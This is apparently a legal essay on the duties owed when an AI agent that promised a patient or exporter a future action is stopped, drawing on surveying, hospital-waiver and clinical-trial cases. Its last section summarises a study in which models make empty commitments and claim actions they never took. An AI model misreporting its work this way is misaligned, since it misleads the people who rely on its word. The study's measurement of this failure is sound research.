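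The surveyors valued the house at £16,500 and reported that it needed no essential repairs. Mrs Smith bought it for £18,000 without commissioning her own survey. About eighteen months later, a chimney flue crashed through the bedroom ceiling. The surveyor had noticed that somebody had removed the chimney breasts on the floor below, but had not checked whether anything was holding up the chimneys.

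Like the patient, Mrs Smith had no contract with the people whose work she relied on. In the House of Lords' *Smith v Eric S Bush*, decided in April 1989, the judges upheld her award of about £4,380 anyway. Lord Griffiths accepted that the disclaimer was clear and prominent, and that it would have protected the surveyors at common law, the law that judges have developed in earlier cases. But the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* also required it to be reasonable, and the surveyors had to prove that it was. Lord Griffiths thought that a judge should always consider four matters:

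- whether the two sides had equal bargaining power;
- whether the buyer could practicably have got the advice elsewhere, given the time and cost;
- how difficult the task was;
- what the practical consequences would be, including who could better bear the loss or insure against it.

Mrs Smith could not negotiate, and a second survey would have meant paying twice for the same advice. Checking the chimneys required only elementary skill. The surveyors would normally be insured, while a buyer left with a worthless house might be ruined. Her fee had also helped to pay for the valuation, and the surveyors knew that about 90% of buyers relied on such valuations although the forms advised them not to.

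The judges heard a second appeal at the same time, from a couple called Harris who had bought a dangerously unstable house after a council's valuer failed to report the problem. The Court of Appeal had ruled against them because the council's disclaimer prevented any duty of care from arising, so there was no liability for the Act to regulate. Its reasoning resembles the argument that a clinic which warns "we may stop" never undertook to continue. The House of Lords rejected that reasoning because it would let any business escape the Act by choosing its words carefully. A court must first ask whether there would have been a duty without the notice, and then whether it is fair to let the defendant rely on the notice.

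The clinic could reply that its warning is not a disclaimer, just as a shop that closes at five is not excluding liability for failing to serve people at six. Like the provider's argument about how much it undertook, this reply is strong against a duty to confirm the scan but weak against a duty to tell the patient when the agent stops. Lord Griffiths's point about difficulty also distinguishes the two duties. Sending patients a message when the agent stops is about as simple as looking at a chimney, while keeping it running without interruption may be hard and sometimes dangerous.

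The exporter would probably get less help. Lord Griffiths reserved his position on industrial property and very expensive houses, whose buyers might be expected to pay for their own survey. Disclaimers also sometimes succeed. According to Estates Gazette's report of *McCullagh v Lane Fox Partners Ltd*, a house buyer who knew that the estate agents accepted no responsibility for their misstatement could not use the 1977 Act to avoid the disclaimer.

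### Where clear notice has no effect

Under the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, which now covers British consumers, a business cannot use a notice, however clear, to exclude liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes. If the clinic carelessly loses track of the patient's request and a treatable tumour grows, nothing it wrote on Monday can exclude its liability. The patient would still have to prove negligence, and switching off an agent that has started making mistakes is not negligent in itself.

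Section 3 of the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* also restricts terms that leave one side free to do nothing. Businesses that deal on their own written standard terms, among others, must show that a term is reasonable if it entitles them "to render no performance at all". The freight company might use this against the provider's termination clause. The exporter can't use it directly, because section 3 protects only the other party to the contract, but he could benefit indirectly if the freight company's challenge succeeded, as with bad faith.

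The EU's Directive 93/13, on unfair terms in consumer contracts, has an annex of terms that courts may regard as unfair. Two entries concern termination:

- a term that lets the business end the contract at its discretion when the consumer has no such right;
- a term that lets the business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds.

The list is only a guide, so a court can still find such a term fair. The directive covers contracts between businesses and consumers, so it normally leaves out third parties. But the clinic's general terms may be a contract with the patient, because she accepted them when she opened her account. If so, she could challenge the clinic's power to withdraw its services "without notice". The exception for serious grounds would still let the clinic switch off a dangerous agent at once.

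The man in the footnote about the release form was Hugo Tunkl, who entered a university hospital in Los Angeles in June 1956. As a condition of admission he released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them with care. He later sued over his treatment by two doctors, and his widow continued the case after his death. The Supreme Court of California refused to enforce the release. It described the kind of transaction in which such releases fail:

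- the business is of a type that people generally think suitable for public regulation;
- it provides a service of great importance, which some people cannot do without;
- it offers the service to anyone who qualifies;
- it has a decisive advantage in bargaining;
- it uses a standard contract and doesn't let customers pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence;
- the customer, or the customer's property, is under its control.

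A release can fail even if only some of these conditions are met, and the hospital met all of them. The judges remarked that a hospital's admission room "contains no bargaining table". The hospital argued that it needed the release because the standard of care for experimental treatment was still unsettled. The judges answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard would take account of the research.

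The clinic fits most of this description, although a patient waiting at home for a message is not under its control as Tunkl was. A bigger difficulty is that *Tunkl* concerns releases from negligence, so she must first show that the clinic was negligent, for instance in not calling her. Californian law has also changed since then. *Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability* criticises courts for asking whether a clause is unconscionable (roughly, grossly unfair) instead of applying the *Tunkl* test, because unconscionability is much harder for customers to prove. The law firm Horvitz & Levy reports that the state's highest court still uses the *Tunkl* test for negligence. But the court held, in the case of a cyclist who hit a pothole in Oakland, that a waiver cannot protect a public body that breaches a statutory duty to keep people safe.

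### Told, went ahead, accepted the risk

The argument from consent is short. The clinic told the patient that it might stop, she went ahead, and so she accepted the risk. Lawyers express the idea in a Latin maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means roughly that you do not wrong someone who consents. A boxer cannot complain about a fair punch. The argument also treats the patient as an adult who can decide for herself which risks are worth taking, and anyone who rejects it had better not do so by implying that she can't. (The company in the Amgen case could make a similar argument from the consent form its patients had signed.)

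One objection is that knowing about a risk is not the same as agreeing to bear the loss. British law adopts this view. Under the 1977 Act, and now the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, people do not accept a risk merely by knowing of, or even agreeing to, a notice that excludes liability for negligence. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues similarly in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) that if you open a window to air a stuffy room, knowing there are burglars about, you have not given a burglar the right to stay in your house.

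The comparison with the burglar is unfair to the clinic in one respect, because a burglar has no right to come in, whereas the clinic told the patient that it might stop the agent and may have had an excellent reason to do so. Thomson's example therefore doesn't show that the clinic must finish the task. It applies better if the clinic stops the agent and then carelessly leaves the patient waiting, since her knowing that clinics sometimes forget to call people didn't give this one permission to forget.

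Another objection is that people without alternatives do not choose freely. The *Tunkl* judges thought that a patient who needs a hospital does not really agree voluntarily to release it from liability. But having only one acceptable option does not invalidate every agreement, since a patient who will die without an operation can still validly consent to it. The cases differ because the surgeon needs the patient's permission to help her, while the hospital used its patient's need to escape a duty it would otherwise have owed. In any case, the objection does not apply to a patient who had another slot and gave it up after a clear warning.

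In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon imagined a city that has to move hazardous waste. The officials put up fences and warn residents to stay away, but some people are exposed anyway, including one who ignores the warning out of curiosity. Scanlon thought this resident's choice to take the risk mattered less than whether the officials had done enough to give people a good opportunity to avoid the danger. If they had, even a resident who never heard the warning might have no complaint.

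On this view the clinic must give the patient a reasonable opportunity to protect herself. What is reasonable depends on how much she stands to lose and how easily the clinic could have done more. Getting her to tick a box is not enough, but the clinic does not have to prove that she agreed to anything or read every word.

### Services that companies might not offer

Companies can reply that they would not offer some services without effective disclaimers. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank escaped liability for a reference because it gave the reference "without responsibility". Lord Reid observed that someone asked for information can refuse, answer with a clear qualification, or simply answer. If the law ignores the qualification, more people will refuse.

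The surveyors in Mrs Smith's case made a similar argument, predicting more claims, gloomier reports and higher fees. Abbey National had already begun offering buyers a choice between a valuation without liability and a report with it. The report involved no extra work for the surveyor but cost £100 more for a £20,000 house and £200 more for a £200,000 one. Few buyers chose it. Lord Templeman calculated that the higher charge would bring in about £150 million a year on a million houses. Lord Griffiths could not believe that the real cost of insurance would come close to that. He preferred a small increase in everyone's fees to leaving one unlucky buyer with the whole loss.

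Whether the companies are right depends on the sums involved. Suppose a clinic's agent handles 10,000 requests a year, 1% of them fail because someone stops the agent, and each failure costs a patient $500. Full compensation would cost the clinic $50,000 a year, or $5 per request, which is unlikely to end the service. Suppose instead that 1% of customs filings fail this way and each failure costs an exporter $20,000. Compensation would then come to $200 per filing. If the freight company charges $100 per filing, it must triple its price or stop offering the service to anyone who won't accept the risk.

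So the reply is more convincing for the exporter than for the patient. Lord Griffiths made a similar allowance for advice on which "breathtaking sums of money" depend, where an adviser might reasonably limit his liability to what his insurance covers. A freight company could do the same, or offer a more expensive filing with compensation and a cheaper one without. That choice would mean little unless the price difference were close to the real cost of the risk, which Abbey National's apparently was not.

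## Patients: professional duties and clinical trials stopped early

So far, the patient and the exporter have had to argue only that they relied on a message, as any stranger could. But the patient is also under the clinic's care, and doctors owe their patients duties that a freight company does not owe its customers. Medicine and law both allow professionals to stop serving a patient or client, but have rules about how they do it.

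### Leaving a patient or a client

American lawyers call it patient abandonment when a doctor stops treating someone who still needs care without giving them a reasonable chance to find another doctor. In *Ricks v. Budge* (1937), a Utah surgeon had been treating a man's infected hand. When the infection got worse and the man returned to the hospital, the surgeon refused to continue because of an old unpaid bill. The man went to another hospital and later lost a finger. Utah's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the surgeon liable. A doctor who takes on a case must stay with it for as long as it needs attention, unless the patient dismisses the doctor or the doctor gives enough notice for the patient to find someone else.

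The court made an exception for agreements that limit the service. For example, a surgeon can agree to perform an operation and leave the aftercare to the patient's own doctor. The patient can arrange that aftercare beforehand because they know when the surgeon's work will end. The clinic might argue that "we may stop at any time" is also a limit of this kind, but it doesn't tell patients when they will need to look for other care.

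Under Opinion 1.1.5 of the American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics*, doctors should tell patients at the outset about anything foreseeable that might interrupt their care. A doctor who is considering withdrawing must also give the patient enough notice to find another doctor, and help with the transfer where appropriate. The initial warning therefore does not replace the later notice. The opinion is a professional standard, not a statute, so breaking it does not by itself give the patient a legal claim.

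Notice does not guarantee that the patient will find another doctor. In *Payton v. Weaver* (1982), a Californian doctor wanted to stop giving dialysis to a woman whose behaviour had disrupted his clinic. He gave her notice and a list of other dialysis centres, but none would take her. Without dialysis she would die. An appeals court held that he had done everything the law required, though the judges suggested that the centres in the area might have to share responsibility for such a patient. This hard decision helps a clinic that wants to stop, but the doctor told his patient before he stopped, and nobody tells the patient waiting for her scan.

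Lawyers have a more detailed rule, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.16, which most states have adopted in some form. A lawyer may withdraw for any reason if this will not materially harm the client. Some reasons justify withdrawing even if it will, such as a client's failure to pay after a warning. The client can dismiss the lawyer at any time. However the relationship ends, the lawyer must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as:

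- giving reasonable notice;
- allowing time to hire another lawyer;
- handing over the client's papers;
- refunding any fee that the lawyer has not earned.

An official comment extends this to a lawyer whom the client has dismissed unfairly.

If the case is already in court, the lawyer may also need the judge's permission to leave. The judge can refuse and make the lawyer continue, even if the lawyer has good cause to leave. Judges are most likely to refuse just before a trial, when a new lawyer would have no time to prepare and a delay would also hurt the other side and the witnesses. The refusal therefore also protects people who never hired the lawyer.

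It would be unwise to give judges the power to keep an AI agent running, as they can keep a lawyer on a case. The lawyer is competent to go on working, but the agent might be malfunctioning. The patient also doesn't need the agent to continue, since a receptionist can confirm her scan.

### When the hospital's agent stops

A hospital that uses an AI agent should still owe its patients the same duties when someone stops the agent, because those duties come from its relationship with the patients and not from its tools. A doctor who goes on holiday has to arrange cover. Likewise, a hospital has not arranged cover if its only list of waiting patients is inside a system that the provider can switch off without notice.

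If the hospital is still looking after the patient, it must take ordinary care, which includes not losing her request. The hospital could object, perhaps rightly, that the rules on withdrawal do not apply because she is still its patient and it has only stopped using some software, but it would still have this duty.

A better objection is that she may not be its patient yet. American courts usually impose a doctor's duties only when there is some sign that the doctor has agreed to treat or advise the person. A scanning clinic that has only put a request in a queue might not have agreed to anything. The duty to follow up would then fall mainly on the doctor who referred her, and that doctor needs to hear about the stop too.

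The reason for her scan also matters. Delaying a routine check may do no harm, but if her doctor suspects a tumour, losing the request can be as dangerous as missing a diagnosis, even though confirming an appointment is clerical work. A hospital that stops an agent should therefore be able to tell which open requests are urgent.

The provider is in a different position because it has no patients. The closest decided cases are about clinical trials in which a drug company supplies a treatment under a contract it can end, while a university hospital deals with the patients.

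### The Parkinson's trial

Eight people with Parkinson's disease joined a University of Kentucky trial of a protein called GDNF. The drug company Amgen hoped the protein would protect and restore the brain cells that the disease destroys. Surgeons implanted a pump in each patient's abdomen, drilled a hole in the skull, and ran tubes from the pump to the brain. For about 33 weeks the pump delivered either GDNF or salt water, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

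The patients sued when Amgen ended the trial, and a federal appeals court decided their case. The opinion by Martin (2006), in *Abney v. Amgen, Inc*, describes three relevant documents:

- The protocol, or plan of the trial, offered patients who finished the first stage up to 24 more months of treatment.
- The consent form, which the patients and the trial's doctors signed, repeated this offer. It also warned that patients might have to leave if the funder stopped the study early "for a variety of reasons".
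- Amgen's contract with the university let Amgen end it "immediately upon written notice".

Amgen was therefore in much the same position as the provider of an AI agent, and the university was in the same position as the clinic. The warning was less definite than "we may stop it before Friday", but the patients received it before their operations.

The June 2004 results were poor. Motor scores improved by about 10% in patients on GDNF and 4.5% in those on the placebo, salt water. Amgen had hoped for a 25% improvement over the placebo. Seven of the 34 patients across all sites improved dramatically, but four of those seven had received salt water. Amgen still continued and gave everyone the drug.

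Amgen stopped the treatment in September. Several patients had developed antibodies that might attack the body's natural GDNF, and some primates given the drug had lesions in a part of the brain that controls movement. Amgen (2005) maintained that letting patients continue could cause permanent harm.

The patients thought Amgen's real reason for stopping the trial was money. They argued that Amgen's patent would soon run out, that only severely ill people would accept the surgery, and that the protein did not keep for long. Amgen produced evidence that it would have gained most by getting GDNF to market quickly. All the Kentucky doctors considered the drug safe and effective. The FDA was willing to let existing patients continue but left the decision to Amgen. Seven of the eight outside experts Amgen consulted advised it to stop.

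Whether GDNF helped patients remained unsettled for some time. Psychiatric Times' *The Continuing Saga of GDNF and Parkinson Disease* (2005) reported signs of dopamine production and new nerve fibres in the brain of a participant who had died. This suggested that GDNF had a biological effect, but not that it improved patients' condition. A later British trial, published in 2019, also missed its primary endpoint.

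### Why the claims against Amgen failed

The patients asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have made Amgen supply GDNF while the case continued. The trial judge had to consider how likely they were to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without the drug, and whether the order would harm others or serve the public interest. He denied the injunction, and the appeals court reviewed only whether he had abused his discretion. The decision therefore does not finally settle what a sponsor owes to the people in its trials.

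The contract claim failed because Amgen had not signed the consent form and the patients had not signed Amgen's contract with the university. The patients argued that the doctors had signed the form on Amgen's behalf. Martin disagreed because Amgen's contract described the university as an independent contractor with no power to bind Amgen, and the doctors controlled the details of the trial. There was also no evidence that Amgen had communicated with the patients, so it had done nothing to make them think the doctors spoke for it.

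The promissory estoppel claim failed for the same reason, since any promise had come from the doctors. Third, the patients claimed that Amgen owed them a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act primarily for another person's benefit. Martin accepted that Amgen might have sponsored the trial partly to help the patients, but found nothing to suggest that the two sides had agreed to make this its main purpose.

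The court discussed Amgen's right to stop only in a footnote. Martin wrote there that even if Amgen had a contract with the patients, the consent form allowed it to stop for scientific reasons, which was "at least arguably" what it had done, and its contract with the university allowed it to end that contract on notice. The court's main reason was that Amgen had probably never owed these patients the drug, so *Abney* does not prove that a disclosed right to stop cancels a company's duties.

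The footnote also leaves some doubt about Amgen's motives. If the consent form allowed Amgen to stop only for scientific reasons, the patients might have avoided its effect by proving that Amgen stopped to save money. But the form's wording, "for a variety of reasons", was broader. The contract with the university required no reason for stopping, but the patients had not agreed to that contract.

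### The university's possible liability

Martin suggested that the patients might have done better to sue the university's review board and the doctors. The consent form did bind the university, which was therefore "arguably" obliged to continue the treatment. Federal rules also make the review board responsible for protecting the people in a trial.

In another footnote he criticised the university for doing a "poor job" of explaining when the trial might end. He urged review boards to make sure patients understand that they can lose a treatment even if they and their doctors believe it is safe and works. A second judge, Daughtrey, joined the whole opinion. The third, Norris, agreed that the patients should lose but declined, without giving reasons, to join the paragraph about suing the university or the footnote criticising it. The remarks were not needed to decide the case, so later courts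 do not have to follow them.

Martin used the same consent form in both footnotes, saying in one that its warning let Amgen stop the study without breaking a contract, and in the other that the university had not properly explained to the patients what might happen to them. These views are compatible because a vague sentence can limit a promise and still fail to warn patients adequately. A patient who reads that the study may stop early probably imagines it stopping because the drug has failed. These patients were convinced that the drug was working, and their doctors agreed, but Amgen stopped the study anyway.

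The patients might well have lost a case against the university, which could have relied on the same warning and had no GDNF unless Amgen supplied it. They might have had a better claim over the poor explanation, or over how the university looked after them once the infusions ended, including what it did about the pumps. Nobody litigated this. The clinic would find it harder than the university to argue that it could not continue, because it can confirm a scan without the provider's software.

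### The two Suthers rulings

Robert Suthers and another participant had already sued Amgen in New York. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients Sue for Amgen Drug*, Suthers, 70, could walk two miles while on GDNF and could no longer bathe himself without it. Both patients had received salt water for six months and then joined a second study in which everyone got the drug. They agreed in the consent form for that study that Amgen "may decide to stop the study at any time".

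In June 2005, a federal trial judge, Castel, refused the patients an injunction in *Memorandum and Order*. He gave the warning more weight than Martin later did. They had known the study could end over their objection, so he found no clear promise that it would continue.

Amgen came closest to making a promise in a telephone call with the patients' doctor, Michael Hutchinson of New York University. Hutchinson had told one of his patients that Amgen would keep him on the drug if the study succeeded, and when he called the project's director at Amgen, the director confirmed this. But Hutchinson did not give the date of the call or identify the patient as either of the two who were suing. The case would have been harder for Castel if Amgen had given Suthers this assurance before his operation. Castel expressly left open what Hutchinson and the university owed.

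In 2006 Castel dismissed the whole case in a second order, also headed *Memorandum and Order*, this time assuming that everything the patients alleged was true. He now accepted that the first consent form might impose some contractual duties on Amgen. Among other things, the form committed Amgen to paying for the treatment of adverse reactions that insurance did not cover. It did not limit Amgen's right to cancel the study, but nothing in it suggested that cancelling would end the duty to pay for an injury. The government's termination clause similarly combines a right to stop with a duty to pay.

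The patients also alleged a promise of GDNF for as long as it helped them, if it proved safe and effective. Castel thought this promise far too unclear to enforce, because it didn't specify who would judge whether the drug was helping, or whether the promise would hold if GDNF helped these two patients but harmed others. A promise like "We will confirm your scan by Friday" doesn't have these problems, so a clinic could not easily use this part of the ruling.

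Castel decided the negligence claim under the comment to § 323, so it mattered whether stopping the trial had left the patients worse off. They alleged that their symptoms had come back, but not that they were worse than before GDNF. They did have pumps and tubes in their bodies, but Castel attributed this harm to their joining the trial, since they had accepted the surgery knowing that they might receive only a placebo.

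He also refused to make the company a fiduciary, partly because a fiduciary could not have run the trial. It would have owed loyalty to each participant, which is hard to reconcile with giving half of them a saline placebo.

### Trials in which the company made the promise

In *Dahl v. HEM*, the company made the promise itself. HEM Pharmaceuticals tested the drug Ampligen on 92 people with chronic fatigue syndrome. Its consent form stated that patients who completed the blinded stage would be offered Ampligen afterwards if the statistics showed it worked better than a placebo. The arrangement was for a free year's supply. When the blinded stage ended, HEM stopped providing the drug, and eighteen patients sued.

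The patients won in *Dahl v. Hem Pharmaceuticals Corporation*, where Kleinfeld (1993) upheld a preliminary injunction requiring HEM to supply the drug for twelve months. HEM had argued that the patients were free to leave at any time, so they had given it nothing binding in return for its promise. Kleinfeld answered that HEM had wanted the patients to go through the tests, not to promise to do so, and that once they had done so there was a contract. HEM was therefore bound even though the patients had been free to leave.

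One patient claimed that HEM had promised her free Ampligen for life, but the trial judge did not believe her. The FDA, citing serious reactions, had refused to let HEM offer the drug to people outside the trials, but it allowed a study in which everyone knew they were getting the drug. Kleinfeld accepted that a court might be wrong to order injections if the FDA had judged Ampligen too dangerous for anybody.

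HEM's promise depended on whether the drug worked, and Kleinfeld mentioned no clause that let HEM stop merely because it wanted to. A clause like the one in Suthers's second form would have made the patients' case much weaker. Even then, they could have pointed out that they had already finished the tests and HEM had its data. Withdrawing the reward after patients have done their part is different from stopping a trial halfway.

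In a later case, the company's assurances came from its own staff and website. Angeline Cacchillo, who had a muscle-wasting disease, made eight 1,200-mile trips for a trial of the drug IPLEX. She alleged that its maker, Insmed, had promised to support her application to the FDA for continued use if the drug worked for her. By the end of the trial she could manage buttons and spend a day shopping, but Insmed refused its support. She also alleged that Insmed had known all along that it could not keep the promise, because it had settled a patent dispute on terms that restricted continued use of the drug to people with a different disease.

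McAvoy (2011), in *Cacchillo v. Insmed Inc*, allowed Cacchillo's claims for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract to continue. He dismissed her claim that Insmed had assumed a duty to help her, because she had not shown that its promise made her give up any other treatment. He decided only whether her allegations, if true, would be enough to support her claims. But the fraud claim resembles the case of a provider that lets an agent promise an answer by Friday when it knows it will retire the agent on Wednesday.

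| Case | Who gave the assurance | What the patients knew about stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Abney* | The university and its doctors | The funder might stop the study early | No injunction against Amgen |
| *Suthers* | The doctor, according to the patients | Amgen could stop at any time | No injunction, then dismissal |
| *Dahl* | The company, in the consent form | The year's supply depended on the drug working | A year's supply, by preliminary injunction |
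| *Cacchillo* | The company's staff and website, according to the patient | Support depended on the drug working for her | Three of her claims could continue |

The patients did better when the company itself had made the promise, but in those cases it also had not clearly reserved a right to stop. We therefore can't tell from these cases which factor matters more. No court here had to decide what a company owes a patient when it promises her a result directly and warns her in the same message that it may stop.

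### What researchers owe when a trial ends

Researchers also have duties that do not depend on what anyone promised. The best-known statement of them is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, which dates from 1964 and which the Association last revised in 2024. It includes these rules:

- Responsibility for protecting participants always rests with the doctors and researchers, and never with the participants, even if they have consented.
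- If the risks turn out to outweigh the potential benefits, the researchers must assess whether to continue, change or immediately stop the trial.
- Before a trial begins, sponsors and researchers must arrange continued access for participants who will still need a treatment that proves beneficial and reasonably safe. Any exception needs an ethics committee's approval, and participants must learn of the arrangements when they consent.

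The last rule would probably not have entitled the Kentucky patients to GDNF, because the trial had not shown that the drug worked. It would have required someone to consider their access to the drug before the surgery. Under the rule about consent, participants who agree to a trial that may stop do not become responsible for protecting themselves when it does.

The *Declaration* is not a law, but regulators in many countries follow the international guideline on Good Clinical Practice, ICH E6. Under this guideline, if a trial ends early for any reason, such as a dangerous side effect or the sponsor running out of money, the investigator should promptly inform the participants and make sure they get appropriate treatment and follow-up.

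### The American funding cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze US foreign aid and ordered work to stop on projects funded by USAID. Some of these were clinical trials with people already enrolled. Stephanie Nolen reported in the *New York Times* that February on a trial in South Africa in which women were wearing an experimental vaginal ring meant to prevent pregnancy and HIV infection. Although the order prohibited further work, Leila Mansoor, one of the researchers, and her colleagues called the women in and removed the rings.

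They refused to leave a device in a woman's body with nobody to monitor it, though they did not claim a right to finish the trial. A consent form warning the women that the trial might stop suddenly would not have changed this, because a woman who agrees that a study may end has not agreed to keep its device in her body.

Nolen's article describes particular trials, while Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, tried to find out how common such problems were. Zeldes, Dudzik and Steinbrook (2025), in *USAID-Funded Clinical Trials Affected by the Trump Administration’s Stop-Work Order*, searched two trial registries and listed 32 trials in 25 countries that the freeze had probably affected. They confirmed 13 from replies and registry entries. They got full answers about only eight trials, and only on condition of anonymity.

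Those eight reported few safety problems. Seven had barely begun enrolling people or were already analysing their data. One trial had a humanitarian waiver that let it go on caring for the people it had enrolled. In the eighth, which provided food in schools, people who feared the project would end mobbed the sites to grab food, though nobody was seriously hurt.

Zeldes and colleagues strongly condemned the order, so they had no obvious motive to play down the harm. But their survey can't show that the freeze was safe for participants. A trial that has reached data analysis usually has nobody left to treat, and the researchers with the most worrying cases may have been the least willing to reply. Zeldes and colleagues list a trial of vaginal rings in South Africa, Zimbabwe and the United States, but the answers were anonymous, so it is unclear whether that trial was among the eight.

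The figure of up to 94,150 participants adds up the actual or planned enrolment in all 32 trials, so it may include people who never joined. A school health programme in Zambia accounts for 28,700 of the total.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, also ended many grants in 2025. That November, Vishal Patel and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that 383 of 11,008 NIH-funded trials, or about 3.5%, had lost a grant between late February and mid-August. The article also counted about 74,000 participants in the minority of those 383 trials that had finished recruiting but were still running. News reports often cite the two figures together, but the second excludes people who had joined trials that were still recruiting. It also doesn't measure how many people missed a treatment, since some universities may have found other money.

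The government relied on termination terms in the awards. Under the general rules for federal grants, an award's terms can let the agency end the award, to the extent the law allows, if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities" (2 CFR 200.340). The standard stop-work clause in federal contracts lets an agency order a contractor to stop for up to 90 days and keep its costs down while the agency decides whether to cancel the order or end the contract. Neither the grant rule nor the clause has an exception for people in the middle of a treatment.

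Funding rules therefore made it harder for researchers to carry out their duties to patients when a trial was stopped. A researcher who keeps working during a suspension normally cannot charge the cost to the grant unless the agency authorises it. Zeldes and colleagues asked the administration to assure researchers that they would not suffer for looking after their participants. NIH handled this better, at least on paper. Under its termination notices, universities could commonly request funds for patient safety and an orderly closeout, but not for more research.

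### From clinical trials to AI agents

The trial cases are useful to a provider whose agent disappoints a clinic's patients. Like Amgen, the provider has a contract with an institution but not with the patients, so it can argue that any promise came from the institution. But Amgen had little to do with the patients. In New York it knew them only by their initials or a number, and independent doctors dealt with them. The provider's software writes to the clinic's patients, and the provider has considerable control over how that software behaves. A court that looks for control over the details of the work, as Martin did, might see the provider as more involved than Amgen was.

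The provider could answer that the clinic decides what the agent is for and that the messages go out in the clinic's name. That answer is reasonable if the clinic chose the wording. It is weaker if the provider designed the agent to give people dates, and weaker still if the provider advertises to patients that it always finishes their bookings. The case would then look more like *Dahl* or *Cacchillo*.

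Castel also had a reason for keeping sponsors at a distance that doesn't apply here. If a drug company were close to the people in its trials, nobody could trust the results. Patients' privacy is a good reason for a provider not to read their files, but it doesn't prevent the provider from alerting the clinic or having the agent send a last message before it stops.

The cases also differ in what the patients wanted. The Kentucky patients asked a court to make Amgen supply a drug that Amgen believed might damage their brains. The judges were understandably reluctant, and the same reluctance would apply to an order to keep a faulty agent running. But it wouldn't apply to the scan itself, which is just as safe if a receptionist books it. The patients also had no other source of GDNF once Amgen stopped supplying it, whereas a scan can still be booked without the agent.

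Consent also works differently. The law requires a trial to obtain informed consent, so the New York participants discussed a 22-page form with a doctor before they signed. The clinic's patient reads one message on her phone. The message may be clearer than the form, but no review board has checked its wording, and she has no doctor with her to ask what happens if the agent stops.

The exporter has much less to rely on than the patients do. He has no doctor, and customs papers have no equivalent of the *Declaration of Helsinki*. If he has given the freight company something it asked for in exchange for the filing, he can use the reasoning in *Dahl*. Otherwise, the rings may be his most useful comparison. If the agent's half-finished filing is blocking the broker's, somebody has to remove it, and an instruction to stop all work on his papers should not prevent that.

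## What AI agents promise and what happens when they are stopped

The patient and the exporter each gave something up because an agent's message named a day. In both cases, the agent would have finished the task if nobody had decided to stop it. But an agent can also send "I will confirm your scan by Friday" when nothing in its software will run on Friday. That promise fails whether or not anybody uses the termination clause.

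### Promises with nothing behind them

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment by six elements. Once a condition *φ* holds, a debtor *x* owes a creditor *y* an action *α* within a time window *δ*, unless a release condition *ρ* frees the debtor. The commitment is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or the way it runs could carry out the action in time. For example, a chatbot that runs only when somebody writes to it makes an empty commitment when it says "I'll remind you tomorrow."

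A termination clause belongs in *ρ*, and the clinic's case involves two commitments, each with its own *ρ*. In the provider's commitment to the clinic, *ρ* includes "either side stops the agent". In the clinic's commitment to the patient, the creditor is the patient, and *ρ* contains only what the message told her. If the message gave only a date, anyone who thinks the clause binds her has to explain why a term in the first *ρ* also belongs in the second. Tang and colleagues don't address this because nobody stops an agent in their tests.

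They assembled 293 requests that invite a promise to act later. Of these, 93 ask for a reminder or follow-up. The rest come in groups of 50, which ask the agent to watch for an event, have somebody call back, deliver something later, or remember something for next time. Four small models that anyone can download answered the requests in five setups. In the basic version, nobody told the models whether they would run again after replying. A reply failed if it did any of the following:

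- it contained an empty commitment;
- it claimed that the agent had done something it had not done;
- it promised a later action without using the tool that would have arranged it.

| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to staff | 23.7% |

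The easiest remedy is to tell the model how it runs, for instance that it cannot act between messages. When the models had no tools, this cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0%, because they more often told the user they couldn't do what was asked. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because the information did not lead them to use it.

A more forceful instruction, to use the right tool or decline, cut failures by 40.6 percentage points when the models had no tools. But when they had a scheduler, it also made them refuse more requests they could have served. Tang and colleagues got slightly better results by checking each reply before the user saw it and having the model rewrite the bad ones. A clinic could do the same with messages to patients.

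A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its replies when it had no tools, and in 1.7% when it also had information about how it ran. It mostly told users that it could not do the task. The comparison is less reliable because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own.

The 45.9% is not a good estimate for a clinic either. Tang and colleagues wrote 153 of the requests from templates, and the models did worst on those. About 12% of replies failed on requests taken from a collection of customer-support messages, which are closest to what patients send. Human annotators who checked a sample disagreed with about three in ten of the failures the automatic judge found. Tang and colleagues calculate that without such disputed cases, the 45.9% would still be at least 31.5%. All the tests were single exchanges in English with simulated tools.

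In these tests, the agent's commitments are always owed to the user. A patient who types her request into the clinic's chat window is a user, so the results have some bearing on her. The exporter only receives a message. Tang and colleagues do not count text that an agent writes on a user's behalf, such as a draft email, as the agent's own commitment. Their figures might therefore leave out the freight company's message, even though the exporter can lose just as much by believing it.

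The most useful finding for third parties is that an empty commitment can be detected in advance, because it depends on how the agent was set up. The clinic and the provider can check that setup before any patient sees a message. If the agent never had a way to confirm scans on Friday, the termination clause is no defense against the patient's claim, because her loss was not caused by anyone's right to stop the agent. The message was already misleading on Monday, which makes her case more like *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where the chatbot misstated the airline's policy.

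The definition can also cover an agent that the provider has already scheduled to retire on Wednesday. If the retirement date counts as part of how the agent runs, a promise to do something on Friday is empty when the agent makes it. The checker that Tang and colleagues built covers only the agent's tools and whether it can run later. A provider could add the retirement date to the checker, and the agent would then never promise to do something after that date. An agent that somebody might stop is different, because it can still keep its promise if nobody stops it.

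### What the provider's customer knows

Providers disclose that they may stop a service, but mostly to their own customers. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms promised advance notice and a refund of unused prepaid fees if it discontinued its services. The terms also included a warning not to rely on the output as the only source of truth. That warning is about wrong answers, so a patient would not learn from it that an answer might never arrive.

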